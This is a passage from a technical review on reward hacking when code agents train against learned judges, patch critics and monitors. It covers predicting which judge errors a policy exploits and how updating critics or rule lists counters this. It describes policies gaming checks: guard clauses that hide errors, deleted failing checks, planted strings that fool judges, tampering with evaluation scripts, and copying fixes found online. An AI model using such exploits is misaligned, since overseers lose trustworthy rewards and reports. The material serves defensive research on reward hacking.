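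Researchers could measure this by saving patches at regular intervals during training and counting the added lines, comments, error handlers and edited files in each. They would need to compare these counts with those from an agent trained on tests for the same issues, because any training can change an agent's style. They should also analyze patches that fail the tests separately. If the failing patches become longer or more heavily commented during training and their critic scores rise, the agent is probably learning to raise its critic score without fixing the issues.

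As with the interactive judge, a possible remedy for patches is to let the judge run the changed code. For Ana's bug, it could create her account, call `balance()` with the address from the issue and find 0 instead of the expected 40 euros. This would take more resources than judging web pages, because one browser can open almost any page, but each repository needs its own working environment. Critics are meant to avoid that setup.

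## Predicting which errors of a judge will be exploited

A trainer can measure a judge's error rate before training, but it would be more useful to know which errors the policy will learn to exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* from how often the policy makes each kind of mistake and how often the judge accepts it. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, not code, so using their method on a patch critic is still only a proposal.

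### Random and systematic errors

If a judge's errors are random, depending only on whether the answer is correct, two rates are enough to predict their effect on training. If a judge accepts a share a of wrong answers and rejects a share b of correct ones, a correct answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, correct answers still earn 0.7 more than wrong ones, so training moves in the right direction, though more slowly than with a perfect judge. At J = 0 the reward contains no information, and below zero it favors wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) tests this theory on Python programs with randomly flipped verdicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that the results agreed with the theory, although false acceptances did more harm than false rejections at the same J.

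Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to write short Python programs, and reversed every test result in randomly chosen groups of attempts. Reversing a group's results turns each advantage A into −A, so reversing a share p of groups makes the average advantage (1 − 2p)A. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the final test score stayed within about one point of the 89.0% reached with correct results, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. Plesner and colleagues caution that random reversals don't represent a judge's persistent blind spots. When a language model predicted the test results instead, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one, in one run each.

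A policy can change how often a judge makes systematic errors, but random errors occur at the same rate throughout training. When Egashira and colleagues' verifier accepted sums close to the right answer, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Another verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, but this only delayed one model's improvement, because the model learned to answer in Chinese. Training thus moves a policy toward answers that the judge consistently accepts by mistake and away from those it consistently rejects by mistake. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on a judge's error rate than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error.

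### Exposure

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen an error that the policy sometimes makes and the judge sometimes accepts. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a number they call exposure:

exposure = responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × judge's false-positive rate on the pattern

Suppose the policy writes 256 responses per step, 1% of them contain a certain wrong pattern, and the judge accepts 90% of those. That pattern's exposure is 256 × 0.01 × 0.9 ≈ 2.3 rewarded errors per step. If the judge accepts only 10%, the exposure is about 0.26. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, the policy never exploited a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

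Lyu and colleagues tested seven judges that compared the policy's answer with a reference answer and accepted or rejected it. They used 14 patterns that earlier work had found to fool judges, such as a lone "{", the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them, or a bare claim that the answer is correct. They submitted each pattern as the answer to 471 problems and measured each judge's false-positive rate.

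The untrained policy almost never wrote these patterns. They appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted all of them would have had an exposure below 0.03. Lyu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 examples of its own correct answers, with each pattern replacing 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers. They built three starting policies this way and rotated the percentages, so that each pattern had a different percentage in each policy. The rotation helps separate a pattern's frequency from the judge's acceptance of it, because a judge may happen to accept the formats that a policy already favors.

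The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each, with eight attempts at each of 32 problems per step. The judge's verdict was the only reward, and there was no KL penalty.

| Runs | Judges | Problems | Starting policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 core judges | Hard and easy | 3 with planted patterns |
| 9 | 3 judges kept for testing the method | Hard | The same 3 |
| 3 | 1 core judge | Hard | No planted patterns |

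A pattern counted as exploited when wrong outputs that contained it and passed the judge had risen, as a share of all evaluation outputs, by at least 5 percentage points in two evaluations in a row.

### How well exposure predicted exploitation

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The AUC in the table, computed over the 24 core runs, is the probability that an exploited pattern had a higher value than an unexploited one.

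| Measure before training | Named the first exploited pattern | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 runs | 0.974 |
| False-positive rate | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Share of responses | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's overall accuracy | Can't rank patterns | 0.379 |

Measured by AUC, exposure predicts exploitation only slightly better than the false-positive rate does. One reason is that many patterns are easy to rule out because the judge in question almost never accepts them. The middle column is more relevant to a trainer who has to decide which error to fix first. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first exploited pattern had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest share of responses.

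These 12 runs started from only three policies, and planted patterns had replaced about a quarter of the examples used to fine-tune them. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained six more policies with two patterns each, planted in 3.0% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more common and the judge accepted the other more often. They recorded their predictions before training. The predictions based on exposure were correct in all six runs. The table shows one run from each of the three setups.

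| Run | Pattern | Share of responses | Accepted | Exposure | Exploited from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim of authority | 2.13% | 61% | 3.33 | Step 60 |
| 1 | Unsupported explanation | 0.59% | 90% | 1.35 | Never |
| 2 | "{" | 2.58% | 69% | 4.55 | Step 40 |
| 2 | "Thought process:" | 0.56% | 86% | 1.24 | Step 170 |
| 3 | Unsupported explanation | 1.40% | 90% | 3.23 | Step 60 |
| 3 | Fake system message | 1.87% | 30% | 1.43 | Never |

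In four further runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated a main run but added a rule rejecting one pattern, as a trainer might after discovering a loophole. Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of these runs, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. When the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first in the original run, the policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 or 20 steps later than it originally had.

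Higher exposure also led to earlier exploitation. With t as the step at which exploitation begins and x as the exposure, the line fitted to the main runs is

log t = 5.64 − 1.03 log x

so doubling the exposure roughly halves the time. For an exposure of 2.3, the formula gives step 119. For an exposure of 1, it gives step 281, near the end of a 300-step run. The lowest exploited exposure, 1.92, therefore probably depends on how long training lasted. It may also depend on the batch size. In a larger batch, the same share of responses produces more rewarded errors per step, but each has less weight in the averaged update. The share of responses that were rewarded errors, 0.75% at an exposure of 1.92, may be easier to apply elsewhere.

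The evidence that planting a pattern more heavily causes exploitation is weaker than the evidence that exposure predicts it. In the core runs, the policy exploited none of the 112 cases planted at the lowest dose, 2 of 112 at the middle dose and 7 of 112 at the highest. The test of this trend gave p = 0.056, and all nine exploited cases involved just four patterns.

### Hard problems

The policy exploited the judge only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved in one or two of eight attempts, compared with five to seven for easy problems. In 7 of the 12 pairs of core runs that differed only in the problem set, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones. On easy problems, even patterns with exposures as high as 9.4 did not spread.

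A rare reward counts for more because the group-normalized advantage is relative to the other attempts at the same problem. When a judge accepts a share q of the attempts, the mean reward is q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)). The advantage of an accepted attempt is therefore

(1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

If the judge accepts six of eight attempts, each accepted attempt gets an advantage of only 0.58. On a hard problem, a wrong answer that the judge accepts is often the only rewarded attempt and gets 2.65, as does the attempt the critic scores highest in a group where every attempt fails the tests. Early in training, the judges that the policy exploited accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. Lyu and colleagues estimate that a rewarded response had an average advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy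 ones. Dropping the division by the standard deviation would narrow this gap only slightly, to about 0.8 against 0.33 to 0.39.

For training to reinforce a pattern, the judge must also accept it more often than the policy's other responses. If the judge accepts the pattern with probability f and the policy's responses overall with probability q, the pattern's average advantage is about (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)). The table uses q = 0.20 for hard problems and q = 0.65 for easy ones.

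| Judge accepts the pattern | Average advantage, hard | Average advantage, easy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | +1.75 | +0.52 |
| 50% of the time | +0.75 | −0.31 |
| 10% of the time | −0.25 | −1.15 |

A pattern that the judge accepts half the time spreads on hard problems but fades on easy ones, where an ordinary answer is more likely to earn the reward. In a secondary analysis, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the share of responses with the pattern by the pattern's average advantage instead of by the false-positive rate, and the AUC rose from 0.974 to 0.993.

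The hard and easy problems came from two sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast. If difficulty explains most of it, critics are riskiest on hard coding problems, where their graded scores are most useful to trainers.

### Later takeovers

Exposure measured before training predicts the first pattern that the policy exploits, but another pattern can later replace it. Replacement began in six runs: two main runs, one run with a blocked pattern, and three of the six runs with two planted patterns. In each case, the judge accepted the later pattern more often than the first.

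In run 2 of the table above, "{" spread first because it was more common. As it filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached 69%, the rate for "{". From then on, only a pattern that the judge accepted more often than "{" could spread further. The judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time, and by step 300 this pattern had replaced "{", although its initial exposure was only 1.24. In run 1, the judge accepted unsupported explanations more often than claims of authority, but the policy had stopped writing unsupported explanations, so they did not replace claims of authority.

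A trainer who looks only for exposures above 1.92 would miss these later patterns, so the audit should also list rare patterns that the judge nearly always accepts.

### When a more accurate judge is easier to exploit

One of the seven judges was a fine-tuned version of another. The fine-tuned judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, and the original was 93.3% accurate. Yet on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. Accuracy on ordinary answers doesn't reflect this weakness, because those answers almost never consist of a single bracket.

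*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had already compared these two judges, using a 7-billion-parameter policy. A rule-based checker first accepted the answers it could match to the reference, and the judge examined the rest. The fine-tuned judge recognized 62% of the correct answers that the rules had missed, against 49% for the original. But the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned judge, and its best average on mathematics benchmarks was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% when trained with the original. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) also found, in reinforcement learning on code, that a judge's accuracy measured before the policy was trained was a poor indicator of how well the judge held up.

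Huang and colleagues found that planted patterns easily fooled judges that wrote out their reasoning, while judges that gave a verdict directly were much more robust. Similarly, in Lyu and colleagues' results, a judge that gave only a verdict accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy never exploited it. Sun and colleagues found the opposite for patches, where their agent exploited the reward model that did not reason first. Judging a patch may require reasoning that comparing two numbers does not, so a direct verdict can't be relied on to protect a patch critic.

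*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) found that a judge's ability to recognize ordinary wrong answers can still matter when the judge sees no reference answer. Policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, working on school mathematics problems, learned to write fluent solutions with a mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. With one judge, acceptance of the smaller policy's answers rose from 57% to 91% while their accuracy fell from 33% to 25%.

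In a small study of 12 combinations of policy and judge, judges with a higher AUC before training tended to accept fewer additional wrong answers after it (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The interval is probably too narrow because several combinations shared a judge or policy. A test of predictors on three further judges was inconclusive. An AI model did the computations and wrote the paper under Wang's direction.

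The two results probably differ because the exploited errors differ. Wang's study measured AUC using wrong solutions much like those the policies later used to fool the judges, whereas the answers Lyu and colleagues used to measure accuracy didn't contain their planted strings. Patches that fool a critic will probably look more like a fluent solution with one mistake than a lone bracket, so the critic's AUC on the policy's own patches is worth measuring, although it doesn't identify which errors will spread.

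### A proposal for patch critics

A trainer could adapt the audit to a patch critic as follows:

1. Choose issues with thorough tests, and let the starting policy make as many attempts at each as it will in training.
2. Run the tests, score every patch with the critic, and compute the advantages that the critic's scores would produce.
3. Read the wrong patches that have positive advantages, and define groups by what is wrong with them.
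4. For each kind of fault, multiply its share of all attempts by its average advantage, including the patches with negative advantages.

The average advantage replaces the false-positive rate because most patch critics give graded scores rather than a verdict. It also takes the difficulty of each issue into account. These are invented results for 200 issues with 16 attempts each:

| Fault | Share of attempts | Average advantage | Product |
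|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the wrong file | 8% | −0.6 | −0.048 |
| Handles only the example in the issue | 5% | +0.2 | 0.010 |
| Guard clause hides the error | 2% | +0.9 | 0.018 |
| Deletes the check that fails | 0.3% | +1.5 | 0.0045 |

The guard clause would be the first concern, although other faults are more common or have a higher average advantage. Deleting the check could become the main concern later.

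Unlike a lone "{", faults of this kind may already be common enough to spread without anyone deliberately adding them. Fine-tuning can also introduce them. Wrong fixes made up 6.9% of the training data that Rajan audited, a larger share than any single pattern had in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, though the 6.9% covers many kinds of fault.

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) ran a similar audit on code, with weak tests instead of a critic as the faulty reward. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs for each short Python problem and flagged those that passed the problem's original tests (about three tests per problem) but failed a set of about a hundred others. During training on the original tests, wrong programs earned rewards mostly on the problems where the audit had flagged programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). Sampling can therefore find faulty rewards without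 a list of known patterns.

The errors that Zhang located did not grow during 400 steps of training. After training, the model's pass rate on unseen problems was only 0.20 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on the additional tests. In the largest category of error, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the policy apparently had no common trick to learn. A critic's errors are more likely to follow a pattern that the policy can carry from one repository to another, because a critic applies the same weights to every issue, whereas each problem here has its own tests with their own gaps.

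That pattern is harder to identify than a known string. A patch may combine a valid repair with a fault, and what the reader finds depends on how they group the faults. If guard clauses make up 4% of attempts and the reader splits them into five kinds, each kind makes up about 0.8% and may look harmless. But training could reinforce all five together if the policy has learned them as one habit.

The audit also needs many sampled attempts. If a pattern doesn't appear in n independent samples, its true share is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Lyu and colleagues took 4,000 samples, which puts an upper limit of 0.19 on the exposure of an unseen pattern, even if the judge always accepts it. With 400 samples the limit is 1.92, the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in their main runs. Sampling that many patches takes far more computing than sampling mathematics answers, and issues without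 tests can be included only if people judge the patches.

An audit of the starting policy can't find faults that appear only later in training, such as the `safe_balance` helper with its own misleading test. Repeating the audit on saved versions of the policy would reveal some of them and show whether a rare fault is about to replace a common one. The audits would have to be close together, because in Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted patterns, exploitation began after 40 to 60 steps and the fastest takeover followed 10 steps later.

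## Updating the critic while the agent learns

To catch faults that appear only later in training, a trainer can keep checking patches during the run and retrain the critic on its mistakes:

1. Sample some of the patches that the current policy is writing.
2. Run thorough tests on them, or ask people to review them if there are no tests.
3. Add the patches that the critic misjudged to its training data, along with similar patches that it judged correctly.
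4. Retrain the critic, check it on a fixed set of labelled patches, and continue training the agent on the new scores.

Suppose that by step 100 the agent often answers Ana's bug with the `safe_balance` helper, which returns 0. If the critic scores one real fix at 0.7 and three helper answers at 0.9 in a group, the fix gets an advantage of −1.73 and each helper answer gets +0.58. The helper fails a test that expects 40 euros. If retraining the critic lowers the helper's score to 0.2, the fix gets +1.73 and each helper answer gets −0.58.

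The third step includes correctly judged patches because the critic might otherwise overcorrect. If every guard clause in the new data is wrong, the critic may learn to reject all guard clauses, including those that handle a missing customer properly.

A trainer can also add a rule that rejects a known fault, without retraining the reward model. The rule takes effect at once and may need only one example, but it covers only the fault that someone described. A third approach gives the reward model the policy's internal states as an additional input, so that its scores can change as the policy changes.

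### Whose attempts the critic learns from

Regularly retraining the critic should help if a critic judges an agent best after training on that agent's own attempts. Shum and colleagues compared critics trained on a Qwen model's attempts, Claude Sonnet 4's attempts, or both. They tested each critic on two Qwen3-Coder models, Flash and Max.

| Critic's training data | Flash: AUC | Flash: ECE | Flash: best of 32 | Max: AUC | Max: ECE | Max: best of 32 |
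|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own attempts | 0.785 | 0.148 | 58.6% | 0.727 | 0.067 | 71.0% |
| Claude's attempts | 0.778 | 0.113 | 58.2% | 0.728 | 0.145 | 70.6% |
| Both | 0.804 | 0.033 | 59.6% | 0.751 | 0.082 | 70.2% |

For Flash, the mixture was best on AUC, calibration and selection. For Max, it had the best AUC, but the model's own attempts gave better calibration and selection. The selection results differ by at most seven issues in 500. The model's own attempts were hardly better than Claude's for ranking, so this comparison is stronger evidence for variety than for matching the agent.

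Shum and colleagues tested a mixture of training data for SWE-RM, but they kept the critic fixed while their agent learned. None of the attempts in that data came from an agent trained on the critic's score. CodeScaler's training pairs did come from a policy in training, but that policy's rewards came from tests. Such data can contain faults that the critic overrates, but not in the form or quantity that training an agent on the critic's score would produce.

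### Retraining at every step

In *Cooper*, Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on mathematics problems and updated the reward model after every policy update. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters and judges an answer by comparing it with a reference answer. It was 89.4% accurate on a benchmark of such judgments.

For each problem, a rule-based checker looks for a correct answer among the policy's 16 attempts. On the benchmark, 96% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct answers. Hong and colleagues therefore use it only to choose a correct answer from the attempts. A second language model then rewrites that answer so that it ends in a wrong result, and the checker confirms that the result is wrong. The reward model trains on the two answers with the same Bradley-Terry loss that CodeScaler uses.

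The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Reward in training | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | Llama 3.2, 1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Rule | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Updated reward model | 58.0% | 42.7% |

Hong and colleagues report an average of 38.91% for Qwen with the fixed reward model, but the five scores they list average 29.17%. Training with the fixed model therefore lowered the average by about 26 points, rather than the 16 they report.

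The agent seems to have exploited the fixed critic. Around step 120, the reward jumped to nearly 1.0 while accuracy on one benchmark dropped from 58% to below 52%. When the critic was updated during training, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept rising.

It is less clear why the updates worked, since the wrong answers in the training pairs were not the policy's own exploits. They may have worked because rewriting a correct answer preserves its style. If the policy has learned a phrase that raises its score, both answers in the pair will tend to contain it, so the reward model learns to ignore it. Hong and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy stayed around 89.7% throughout, but that figure comes from ordinary answers, which may not contain the exploit. Using the updated reward model to score late answers from the run with the fixed reward model would show whether it had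 learned to reject them.

A version for code could have a model break a patch that passes the tests, for instance by changing `email.lower()` to `email.lower`, and pair the two patches. These pairs would teach a critic to notice small errors, but they would include the guard clause only if the model breaking the patch happened to write one. An issue that no attempt solves would yield no pair, so the critic would learn nothing new about the hardest issues.

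The updated reward model beat the rule by only about half a point and needed the rule at every step. A trainer who tested every patch to update a critic would have little reason to keep the critic. Updating makes more sense if it works when only a small share of the patches are tested.

### Retraining in rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, retrained the reward model less often but studied the choices about how to retrain it more closely. They used general text instructions and, like Gao and colleagues, treated a large reward model as the true reward. This model had 7 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the policy had 410 million.

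In each of four rounds, the latest policy gave two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the large model labelled the better one, and a new proxy trained on these comparisons. The policy then trained against the new proxy for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues repeated most setups with eight random seeds.

After the first round, the true reward fell below zero once the policy moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive even at large distances. The improvement shrank after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in every setup.

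Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the amount of data, and a result from another of their setups supports this explanation. Training on a sample from all rounds that was no larger than one round's data worked only slightly better than training on the newest data alone. Forgetting old comparisons therefore did little harm here. The benefit of more data may be unusually large in this experiment, because Gao and colleagues' proxies were barely better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons. A critic already trained on 100,000 trajectories would improve much less with another thousand unless they contained something new.

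Wolf and colleagues also varied where the policy started each round. Restarting from the original policy each time was the most reliable. When they continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round, and its average true reward did not exceed zero in the third or fourth. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's outputs. Mixing the weights of older and newer policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

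An agent could get stuck in the same way. If all 16 attempts at Ana's bug contain the same guard clause, a corrected critic gives them all the same low score, so every advantage is zero. The agent can recover only if it still sometimes writes a real fix. A trainer who discovers an exploit late should consider returning to a policy saved before the exploit spread, as well as correcting the critic.

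### Adding rules as new shortcuts appear

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team updated a monitor's list of rules rather than a critic. The monitor was for an agent whose underlying reward came from tests. Tests examine only the finished patch, so an agent can pass them by finding the developers' fix online.

The team first measured how often attempts involving such behavior passed. The agent retrieved material containing the solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72.3% of those passed, compared with 60.0% of all attempts. It tampered with the evaluation scripts in 8.3% of attempts, but only 41.5% of those passed. Training on test results would therefore tend to reinforce retrieving solutions.

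The monitor checks an attempt's commands, network access, version-control operations and edited files against a list of forbidden patterns. A match lowers the reward. After each training interval, a language-model agent reviews a sample of recent attempts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds recurring shortcuts to the list and resumes training. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench, and its last row is the sum of the other two.

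| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the tests without breaking a rule | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed the tests but broke a rule | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The monitored agent scores almost eight points lower on tests alone, as expected if the monitor removed real shortcuts. But the monitor that shaped the training also classified successes as clean. If the agent learned a shortcut that no rule describes, the first row includes successes that relied on it. To rule this out, people or a separately built monitor would have to review a sample of clean successes from both agents.

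The 20-point gain in clean successes also depends on when in training the agents were compared. The unmonitored agent's clean results fell sharply late in training, so an earlier version of it would have come closer to the monitored agent. Because the comparison is between a monitor and no monitor, it doesn't measure how much revising the rules contributed. A run that kept the original list of rules throughout would provide that comparison.

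The paper concludes from this and other experiments that no fixed reward can stay effective as a policy improves, so the verifier and agent must develop together. It describes a cycle in which a verifier guides the policy until the policy outgrows and exploits it, and an improved verifier then restores progress until the policy outgrows that one too. The monitor's history fits this account, but the general claim goes further than the evidence. Zhu and colleagues' fixed reward model was still improving their policy after 650 steps. The paper also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide correctness for all possible programs. The theorem rules out a perfect verifier, but it doesn't show that a particular policy will find a particular verifier's errors before training ends.

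### Reading the policy's internal states

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes R2M, a method that adapts a reward model without new labels. R2M uses the policy's hidden states, the lists of numbers the policy computes for each token as it writes. In preliminary tests, the hidden states of two answers with the same preference label resembled each other more than those of answers with different labels, especially in the policy's later layers.

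An ordinary reward model condenses the prompt and answer into one vector, and a small final component, the scoring head, turns that vector into a score. R2M adds a module that uses this vector to pick out relevant information from the policy's last-layer hidden states and forms a second vector. The scoring head then receives a weighted average:

final vector = (1 − ω) · new vector + ω · original vector

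ω = max(½ + ½ · cos(πt/T), Ω)

Here t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and Ω is a minimum weight for the original vector. That vector's weight starts at 1 and falls to one half midway through training, or to Ω if Ω is larger. After every policy update, R2M trains only the added module and the scoring head, which takes little compute because the rest of the reward model stays unchanged.

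Huang and colleagues tested R2M on dialogue and on summaries of forum posts. These are the win rates with one of their two reinforcement learning algorithms. The dialogue figures come from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Fixed, after extra training on labelled preferences | 30.5% | 67.3% |
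| Only the scoring head updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| Hidden states added, no updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M performed best on both tasks, and its dialogue answers were shorter than those from training with the fixed model. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered its dialogue result to 25.4%, so the states seem to carry useful information. On a standard set of preference comparisons, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

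Updating only the scoring head improved results on dialogue but lowered them by more than eight points on summaries, so changing a reward model during training does not by itself prevent overoptimization. However, the extra training on labelled preferences hurt summaries similarly, so the summary setup may be sensitive to any change in the reward model.

R2M's main weakness for a patch critic is how it chooses training pairs. In each group, it treats the highest-scoring answer as better and the lowest-scoring answer as worse. If the critic gives the guard clause 0.71 and the real fix 0.70, the update treats the guard clause as the better patch and widens the gap. The hidden states may improve the scores enough to correct some errors, but R2M has no signal from outside the two models to show when a confident score is wrong.

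A second part of its loss, the entropy of a softmax over the group's standardized scores, could make this worse. Standardizing removes the scale, so multiplying every gap between scores by ten leaves this term unchanged. Minimizing it can therefore only change the pattern of the scores, although Huang and colleagues write that it enlarges the gaps. The term is lowest when one answer scores far above the others, and with group-normalized advantages, that pattern gives a single attempt the largest possible advantage. Huang and colleagues argue that random noise between equally good answers cancels out on average, but a consistent preference for guard clauses would not.

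R2M would also be harder to run on an agent because agent trajectories are much longer than dialogue answers. The dialogue answers had at most 512 tokens, whereas of the trajectories Shum and colleagues scored, only 12.5% fit within 32,000 tokens. At 4,096 two-byte numbers per token, the hidden states of a 50,000-token trajectory take up about 0.4 gigabytes, and those of 256 such trajectories take up about 105 gigabytes. Huang and colleagues suggest placing a copy of the added module on the policy's machines, so that only one vector per answer has to be sent in each direction.

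### How many patches to check

None of these experiments retrained a code critic while an agent learned from it. Hong and colleagues worked on mathematics, Wolf and colleagues on general instructions, and Huang and colleagues on dialogue and summaries. The Qwen team worked on code, but its monitor supplemented tests. The cost of checking patches therefore has to be estimated.

Suppose the agent writes 256 patches per step and the trainer runs tests on 13 of them, about 5%. If 1% of patches contain a certain fault, the chance that the sample contains at least one is

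1 − 0.99¹³ ≈ 12%

Over 20 steps the trainer checks 260 patches, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99²⁶⁰ ≈ 93%. The table compares this with two variations.

| Patches checked per step | After 1 step | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 at random | 12% | 73% | 93% |
| 13 at random, but tests catch only half of the faulty ones | 6% | 48% | 73% |
| 13 from the highest-scoring quarter | 41% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |

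The last row assumes that the critic overrates the fault so much that all the patches containing it score in the top quarter, where they make up 4%. Training also reinforces the highest-scoring patches most. A trainer should still check some lower-scoring patches, because a sample of high scores can't reveal correct patches that the critic underrates.

Judging by Lyu and colleagues' runs with two planted patterns, updating the critic every 20 steps may be often enough to catch the first exploit but not a second that takes over quickly. If the odds of a fault grow by 5% per step, its share rises from 1% to about 2.6% in 20 steps.

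The 260 checked patches would contain 2.6 faulty ones on average, which is enough to write a rule but probably not to retrain a critic. To find more, the trainer could search the saved patches for similar ones and test those too. Over 300 steps, the random checks alone would produce 3,900 labelled patches, more than the 2,636 trajectories that Pan and colleagues used for their critic.

Issues without tests need a person's judgment, and users already provide some in their replies to coding assistants. The Qwen team had a language model label 535,737 rounds of conversation between the company's engineers and a coding assistant. Excluding opening requests, 20.0% of the engineers' replies were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. A critic could learn from these replies, though the few positive ones would give it little evidence about good patches. The team instead trained the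 assistant directly on the replies, arguing that a policy would learn to exploit a fixed reward model built from them.

### How updating can fail

The checks may miss the same errors as the critic. If the tests accept guard clauses, checking more patches only adds more of these clauses to the critic's data, labeled as successes. Human review can fail too. In a study by Wen and colleagues, students accepted more of the wrong programs after the model was trained. Trainers therefore need tests or reviewers that don't depend on the labels the critic first learned from.

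Retraining can also undo earlier corrections. Once the agent stops writing guard clauses, the new samples no longer contain them. A critic trained only on recent patches may then overrate guard clauses again, and the agent may return to writing them. Wolf and colleagues saw little harm from discarding old data, but they ran only four rounds and did not track individual exploits. Keeping every confirmed mistake in the training data takes little storage. Testing each new critic on a fixed set of old exploits and unusual correct patches can show whether it has become worse before the agent trains on it.

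A changing reward can also make training unstable. The agent may have spent 50 steps learning something that the next critic penalizes. It may also start exploiting another fault, as Lyu and colleagues' policy did after they blocked the first. Small, frequent updates make each change less abrupt but leave less time to check each new critic. Whatever the interval, the same version of the critic should score all attempts in a group, because an advantage computed from two versions' scores partly measures the difference between the versions.

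Updating the critic also makes the reward curve hard to interpret. If a new critic scores guard clauses lower, the average reward can drop even though the agent hasn't changed, and a more lenient critic can make a failing run look successful. The trainer should therefore measure the agent's progress by running tests on a fixed set of issues that neither the agent nor any version of the critic trains on.
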